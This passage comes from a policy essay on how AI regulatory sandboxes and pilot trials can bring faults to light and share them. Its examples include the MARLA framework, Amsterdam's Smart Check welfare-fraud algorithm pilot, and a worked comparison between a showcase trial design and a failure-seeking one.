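A lesson can also lose its detail between the exit report and the annual report. Suppose sandboxes in five countries each test a different recruitment tool, and all five tools reject good candidates who took a career break. The exit reports describe the fault precisely, but the firms keep them confidential. One annual report mentions "a fairness issue in one employment system", another mentions "data quality problems", and a third omits the fault because the firm fixed it. An official at the AI Office who read all five annual reports could not tell that the tools had the same fault.

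### MARLA

*MARLA* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, September 2026) is a proposal meant to make such reports easier to combine. It divides regulatory learning into five stages: map, assess, report, learn and adapt. The cycle runs at three levels: local (the firm and its testers), national and European.

In the recruitment example, lawyers and engineers would first turn a legal requirement into a test. They might decide that testing "accuracy" includes comparing the scores of equally qualified candidates with and without a career break. The testers would then run the comparison and report the results in a structured form. The national authority and the AI Office could compare these with results from other sandboxes. The last stage would be to change the guidance, a technical standard or the law.

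Buscemi and colleagues argue that the first three stages each produce knowledge that compliance reports tend to omit. While mapping the requirement, for example, the engineers might discover that nobody has agreed how large a gap between the two groups is acceptable. A firm that picks a threshold and passes its own test has complied, but the regulator has not learned that the threshold was a guess. The paper recommends recording such choices because together they could inform later standards.

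The cycle also uses evidence from outside sandboxes, including serious incident reports and monitoring after sale, which can reveal faults that appear only with wide use.

MARLA deliberately does not specify how to test or report on any requirement. Its designers argue that it is too early to standardise methods while experts still disagree about thresholds. They acknowledge that the scheme therefore offers no help with the hardest step, turning a legal concept into a measurement. Without common measurements, five authorities could follow the same five stages and still produce reports that nobody can compare.

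The final steps are also the least tested. The paper describes two pilots of the scheme, but its example of a lesson moving from the national to the European level is only prospective. One of its authors works at the AI Office, so at least one person there knows about the idea. But MARLA is a research proposal, and no official is required to use it.

### Who has to listen

CybeRights Center's *Sandboxing Governance Models for Trustworthy AI and Data Use* (2026), which collects the views of researchers, officials and lawyers, puts more emphasis on the policymakers who receive the lessons. One contributor argues that three practical conditions matter more than making sandboxes look more scientific: each project should identify the problem it is meant to clarify; the officials running it need expertise, time and independence; and the lessons must reach EU policymakers who are prepared to act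 on them.

The contributors also worry about which lessons reach legislators. They want authorities to collect cases of failure, and they warn against treating sandbox evidence as an automatic reason to weaken safeguards. A firm in a sandbox has every reason to tell officials that a rule is costly or confusing, while a person protected by that rule is unlikely to be at the meeting. The legislature could therefore receive many accurate complaints and hardly any evidence of harm. Some complaints would deserve action, since a confusing rule may protect nobody. But a few months of trials without an injury would be a poor reason to repeal a safeguard against rare accidents.

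### China's route to national policy

China has largely solved the problem of who should act, because the ministry that launches a trial normally decides whether to extend it, and local leaders have career reasons to want their trials to spread. In Wang and Yang's study, the share of completed experiments that became national policy was twice the adoption rate for the American nudges. The two rates are not directly comparable, because a national policy is a much bigger step than a reworded letter, and a Chinese ministry usually starts a trial with national adoption in mind.

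The two systems also fail differently. American cities paid little attention to whether their trials had worked. The Chinese government responds to results, including some that seem to be due more to luck than to the policy.

China's system is much weaker at spreading news of failure. A ministry that stops adding sites to an unsuccessful trial acts on the lesson in a narrow sense, by protecting the places that have not yet joined. But it seldom explains why it stopped, so another ministry could repeat the mistake with a similar policy, and a company could sell the same faulty system to a city that never took part.

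Officials may pass on warnings privately, and a confidential report can be franker than a public one. But a private warning reaches only the people its author thinks to tell.

### Lessons that cross borders

The same AI product can be sold in dozens of countries, so when one regulator finds a fault, all the others could benefit from knowing about it. Findings about gaps in one country's rules are less useful abroad. Spanish regulators, for example, have little direct use for the finding that British law has no provision for change control plans. Yet most of what AI sandboxes publish concerns the rules, while details of product faults tend to stay in confidential exit reports.

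Regulators borrow each other's solutions. The FDA, the MHRA and Health Canada published joint principles for change control plans in 2023, after Congress had given the FDA its new power. The Airlock then examined how such plans might work with British products, and the MHRA report recommended putting them into law. The idea spread easily, but each country still has to pass its own legislation.

Officials who borrow evidence from abroad may not check whether it applies to their own setting. In the Brazilian experiments, officials on average valued studies from rich and poor countries equally, although a result from a rich country might depend on postal services or tax records that a small Brazilian town lacks. This does little harm when the foreign evidence warns of a problem, since checking for a problem that turns out to be absent takes little effort. It is riskier when the evidence is a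 trial that found no problems.

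## Which designs make a trial more likely to expose failure?

The sites, measures and stopping conditions that organisers choose before a trial begins determine much of what it can find. Choices that expose more failures usually require more money or time, or make firms less willing to take part.

### Random and hand-picked sites

A ministry that chooses trial offices by lot can't steer the trial towards those where the product is likely to do well. The draw may also include conditions that nobody thought to list. But a draw of only a few offices can easily miss an important kind of office. Officials can prevent this by stratifying, which means sorting offices into groups, such as those with paper files and those with digital records, and drawing some from each. They need data on every office to do this, and some of the offices they draw won't want to take part.

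Banerjee, Chassang and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Experimenters*, explain why some decision-makers randomise and others hand-pick. In their model, an experimenter wants a decision that is good by her own judgement but must also satisfy a sceptical audience, such as a regulator. She maximises:

λ × (value under her own beliefs) + (1 − λ) × (value under the audience's least favourable beliefs)

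λ is the weight the experimenter gives her own judgement, and it is 1 if she cares about nothing else. In a hand-picked experiment, a sceptic can always point to cases she left out, so she falls short of the ideal by at least (1 − λ)ξ, where ξ measures how much the missing cases could matter. In a randomised experiment with N participants, the shortfall is at most √(1/N). She should therefore randomise once √(1/N) is smaller than (1 − λ)ξ. If ξ is 1/8, that takes more than 256 participants when λ is 0.5, and more than 6,400 when λ is 0.9.

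The model is about which people in a representative sample get the product, not which towns host the trial. But its result for small samples suggests that a ministry with money for only five sites may learn more by choosing them carefully. The best choice depends on what it wants to learn. Banerjee and colleagues describe a firm that tries new machinery with its best teams so that operational errors don't obscure the result. That is a sensible way to judge the machinery, but a safety trial needs to include those errors.

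Gechter, Hirano and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting Experimental Sites for External Validity*, studied how to choose trial sites. They were planning trials of a programme that helps migrant workers in South Asia send money home by phone. An earlier trial in Bangladesh had used a promising migration route, which was long and led to a poor district. Using a model based partly on that trial, they simulated how well trials at different sites would guide decisions about hundreds of other routes.

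A trial at a single site chosen at random was almost useless. Choosing the sites with the largest expected benefit, and assuming that other places would respond the same way, could do more harm than running no new trial. The best trial sites were fairly typical places where it was uncertain whether the programme would be worth its cost. In Bangladesh, decisions based on trials at the worst pair of sites achieved about 13 per cent of the welfare gain achieved by decisions based on the best pair.

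*Externally Valid Selection of Experimental Sites via the k-Median Problem* (2024) offers a mathematical argument for a related rule. A ministry that can afford k trial sites should choose them to minimise the total distance from every place to its nearest site, where distance means how much two places differ in, for example, income or record-keeping. Officials have to decide which differences count. Gechter and colleagues point out that minimising distance alone ignores places where the answer is already obvious. In *Decision Theoretic Approaches to Experiment Design and External Validity* (2016), Banerjee, Chassang and Snowberg conclude that even with a large sample, applying results elsewhere remains a matter of judgement.

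### Difficult sites

Trials at typical sites are a good guide to where a programme is worthwhile, but they can miss a fault that occurs only in unusual places. Including an office with poor records or too few staff makes such a fault more likely to occur during the trial. The best evidence comes from cases where difficult sites were included late. China's county fiscal reform harmed poorer counties, few of which had joined the early waves. Google's eye-screening system rejected many images in Thai clinics that had no dark room.

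Difficult sites cost more to run, and their failures are harder to interpret because the office, rather than the product, may have caused a bad result. Comparing the product with the office's usual method helps to show which was responsible. Organisers should also choose difficulties that many later users will share. An office with paper files is worth including if one office in ten has them, but probably not if no other office in the country does.

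### Expansion in random order

Karthik Muralidharan and Paul Niehaus argue in *Experimentation at Scale* (2017) that many experiments are too small to guide policy. They recommend drawing sites from the whole population a policy will reach, treating large numbers of people, and assigning whole areas instead of individuals. In one of their studies, the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh introduced biometric cards for welfare payments in a random order across 157 subdistricts with 19 million people.

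This design deals with several problems that make small trials misleading. The government ran the scheme itself, so the study tested ordinary administration. Each area was large enough for people's effects on one another to appear, and the areas still waiting for the scheme served as a comparison group.

A health ministry could expand an AI tool to 200 hospitals in the same way, starting with 10, then adding 30, then the remaining 160. If a fault can occur at one hospital in ten, the first random group has about a 65 per cent chance of including such a hospital, and the first 40 have about a 99 per cent chance. But the ministry must pause long enough between steps to see the harm, and some hospitals have to wait for a tool that may be good. Politicians also lose the power to put favoured places first.

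### Stop rules and outside evaluators

In 2023 the city of Amsterdam tried out Smart Check, an algorithm that flagged welfare applications for investigation. Investigators could demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. Before the trial, the city had run the model on earlier applications, with no consequences for the applicants, and found that people with non-Western nationalities were almost twice as likely as others to be wrongly flagged. It then adjusted the training data. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's public description of the tool in the Algorithm Register, the new version was fairer than staff on almost every sensitive characteristic.

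The live pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications. Smart Check flagged more people than the city intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. It was also biased in the opposite direction. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* found that Smart Check wrongly flagged women 22 per cent more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others.

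The city was monitoring bias and accuracy, but the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) mentions no numerical limit for either. The project manager wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. The politician in charge stopped the pilot that November. A few months later he said that he would have found it hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias".

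Both positions were defensible. Suppose the pilot included 800 men and 800 women, and the tool wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the men and 12.2 per cent of the women. The rate for women is 22 per cent higher, but a gap this size could easily arise by chance. If the city had fixed a stop rule in advance, it would have had to decide how large a gap was unacceptable and how many cases it needed to measure a gap that large. Such a rule makes it harder for a sponsor to explain away bad results, though it can also stop a good product by chance.

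A stop rule should account for what happens after the trial ends. After piloting Smart Check, Amsterdam went back to caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. It is unclear how well the pilot compared the caseworkers with the tool. The Pulitzer Center reports that a person reviewed each application alongside Smart Check, but Lighthouse Reports says the tool fully replaced the old screening, which made a comparison impossible.

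Outside evaluators can ask questions that a sponsor has overlooked or would prefer to avoid. Lighthouse Reports found that Smart Check was also more likely to wrongly flag parents, a group the city had not examined. But outsiders need access to data. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and sent them the totals. The analysis took eight months, and the journalists still had to place some trust in the city. Structured testing also adds to regulators' costs. Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) note in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* that an authority can give legal guidance on its own but needs technical experts once a sandbox includes such testing.

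### Publishing failed trials

When organisers publish failures, others can check for the same fault and judge more accurately how often a product works. Medicine provides the best evidence of what happens when failures go unpublished. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Erick Turner and colleagues, 2008) compared journal articles with the US drug regulator's records. Journals had published 37 of the 38 trials with positive results. Of the other 36 trials, 22 never appeared, 11 appeared in a form that made them look positive, and three appeared as negative or questionable.

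A public register that lists every trial before it starts would make missing results easy to spot. The main drawback is that it may deter firms from taking part. CIPL's *Learning from Practice* (2025) lists bad publicity, loss of confidentiality and the risk of enforcement among firms' reasons for hesitating to join sandboxes. It also warns that exit reports may achieve little unless regulators share and use the lessons.

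### How drug trials grow

Drug developers normally test a new medicine in stages. In Phase I, researchers usually give the drug to a few dozen people, mainly to look for toxic effects. As Banerjee and colleagues explain, researchers choose healthy volunteers so that they can tell a reaction to the drug from a symptom of disease. Phase II typically involves up to a few hundred patients, and Phase III often involves thousands, randomly assigned to the drug or a comparison treatment. An independent board can review the results of a large trial as they come in and recommend stopping it.

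In the triage example, the trial in one teaching hospital resembled Phase I, but the ministry skipped the later stages, which would have tested how the tool worked for ordinary patients.

Monitoring continues after a drug goes on sale, because even Phase III trials are too small to reveal every harm. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after its approval, when a long randomised trial found that it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Heart attacks and strokes are already common among older people, so individual doctors could not easily tell that the drug was causing more of them. Monitoring after release therefore needs comparison groups as well as incident reports. It also needs a permanent budget, whereas pilot funding usually runs out.

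Drug trials are an imperfect model for AI trials. They can take years, and a developer may replace the software several times in that period. They also often exclude frail patients.

### Two trials of one tool

Suppose a ministry has €500,000 to test an AI tool that flags benefit applications for investigation. It could design the trial to win support for the tool or to find its faults.

| | Showcase design | Failure-seeking design |
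|---|---|---|
| Sites | Five volunteer offices with digital records | One office with paper files, one short of staff, one where many applicants need an interpreter, and two drawn at random |
| Applications | 20,000 | 6,000 |
| Measures | Processing time, staff satisfaction and money saved | Wrongful flags and missed cases, by office and type of applicant, compared with caseworkers |
| Evaluator | The ministry and the vendor | A university team with the right to publish |
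| Stop rule | Project board decides | Pause at any office where the tool wrongly flags 10 or more of the first 100 honest applicants checked |
| Spending | €200,000 on offices, €200,000 on processing, €100,000 on training and a survey | €260,000 on offices, €60,000 on processing, €120,000 on checks, €60,000 on the evaluator |

In the failure-seeking design, investigators check 3,000 applications, including some that the tool did not flag, without seeing the tool's answers. At each office, nobody acts on the tool's flags until it has passed the first 100 checks there.

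Now suppose caseworkers wrongly flag 5 per cent of honest applicants at every office. The tool wrongly flags 4 per cent at offices with digital records, but 15 per cent at offices with paper files, because it misreads scans. The showcase can't reveal this, since none of its offices has paper files. The failure-seeking trial has about a 94 per cent chance of pausing at the paper office after the first 100 checks.

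If one office in ten uses paper files and all offices are the same size, the national rate is 5.1 per cent (0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 15). That is almost the same as the caseworkers' rate, so even an accurate national average would not reveal the problem. With results for each office, the ministry could introduce the tool where records are digital and fix the scanning elsewhere.

The failure-seeking design has weaknesses too. Even if the tool were exactly as accurate as caseworkers, the stop rule would have about a 13 per cent chance of pausing it in at least one of the five offices. If an unsuspected problem affected one office in five, the two random offices would have only a 36 per cent chance of including an affected office. The trial is also smaller than the showcase, so an error that affects one application in 10,000 everywhere would have a 45 per cent chance of occurring in it, compared with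 86 per cent in the showcase, although the showcase employs nobody to look for it.

### Risk, secrecy and delay

Trials at difficult sites can expose the people least able to cope to harm. Amsterdam's Participation Council, which included benefit recipients and their advocates, opposed Smart Check before the pilot. It argued that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens" and was disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. The council's earlier comments had persuaded the city to use fewer variables and leave out age, but the city ran the pilot despite the council's objection.

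Supporters of testing at difficult sites can reply that people there will otherwise first encounter the product after expansion, when fewer staff are checking it. This argument is good if the government is likely to adopt the product anyway, but much weaker if those people would face it only because of the trial. A ministry should decide whether a tool is acceptable in principle before testing it on anyone. Running the tool silently at first also reduces the risk, but Amsterdam's experience suggests that a silent test can't replace a live one. Where a mistake could kill, organisers should begin with the best-equipped site and add harder ones as staff learn to catch the common errors.

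Few firms will join a voluntary scheme that punishes or publicises every fault, and those that do will report few faults. Regulators can instead promise not to fine firms for faults they report promptly, punish concealment severely, and leave firms' names out of published summaries. If a product is too dangerous for a voluntary scheme, regulators can make testing a condition of entering the market, as California does for driverless cars.

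Long trials can also do more harm than they prevent. If a tool would spare 100 people a month a wrongful investigation, six more months of testing would leave 600 people wrongly investigated. If the extra testing has a 10 per cent chance of preventing a fault that would harm 10,000 people in a similar way, it spares 1,000 people on average and is worth the delay. At a 5 per cent chance, it spares only 500 on average, fewer than the delay harms. Expanding in random steps reduces the harm from delay, because some places get the tool while others wait.

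Some critics would put the money into incident reporting and post-market surveillance rather than trials. These cover far more users than any trial, so they can find rare failures and harms that appear only with wide use. Some harms are also hard to establish in advance. Hilde Weerts, a researcher quoted in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, says that "you can only really determine discrimination once it has already occurred".

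But surveillance detects a fault only after it has harmed people, often many of them. If one victim in 20 reports a problem and a regulator needs three reports to see a pattern, the fault will have harmed about 60 people by then. If trial staff notice half of all failures, they will see three after about six. People may also never report a harm they can't recognise. An applicant wrongly flagged by an algorithm may not know one was involved, so a ministry that relies on complaints would still need to check a random sample of decisions after expansion.
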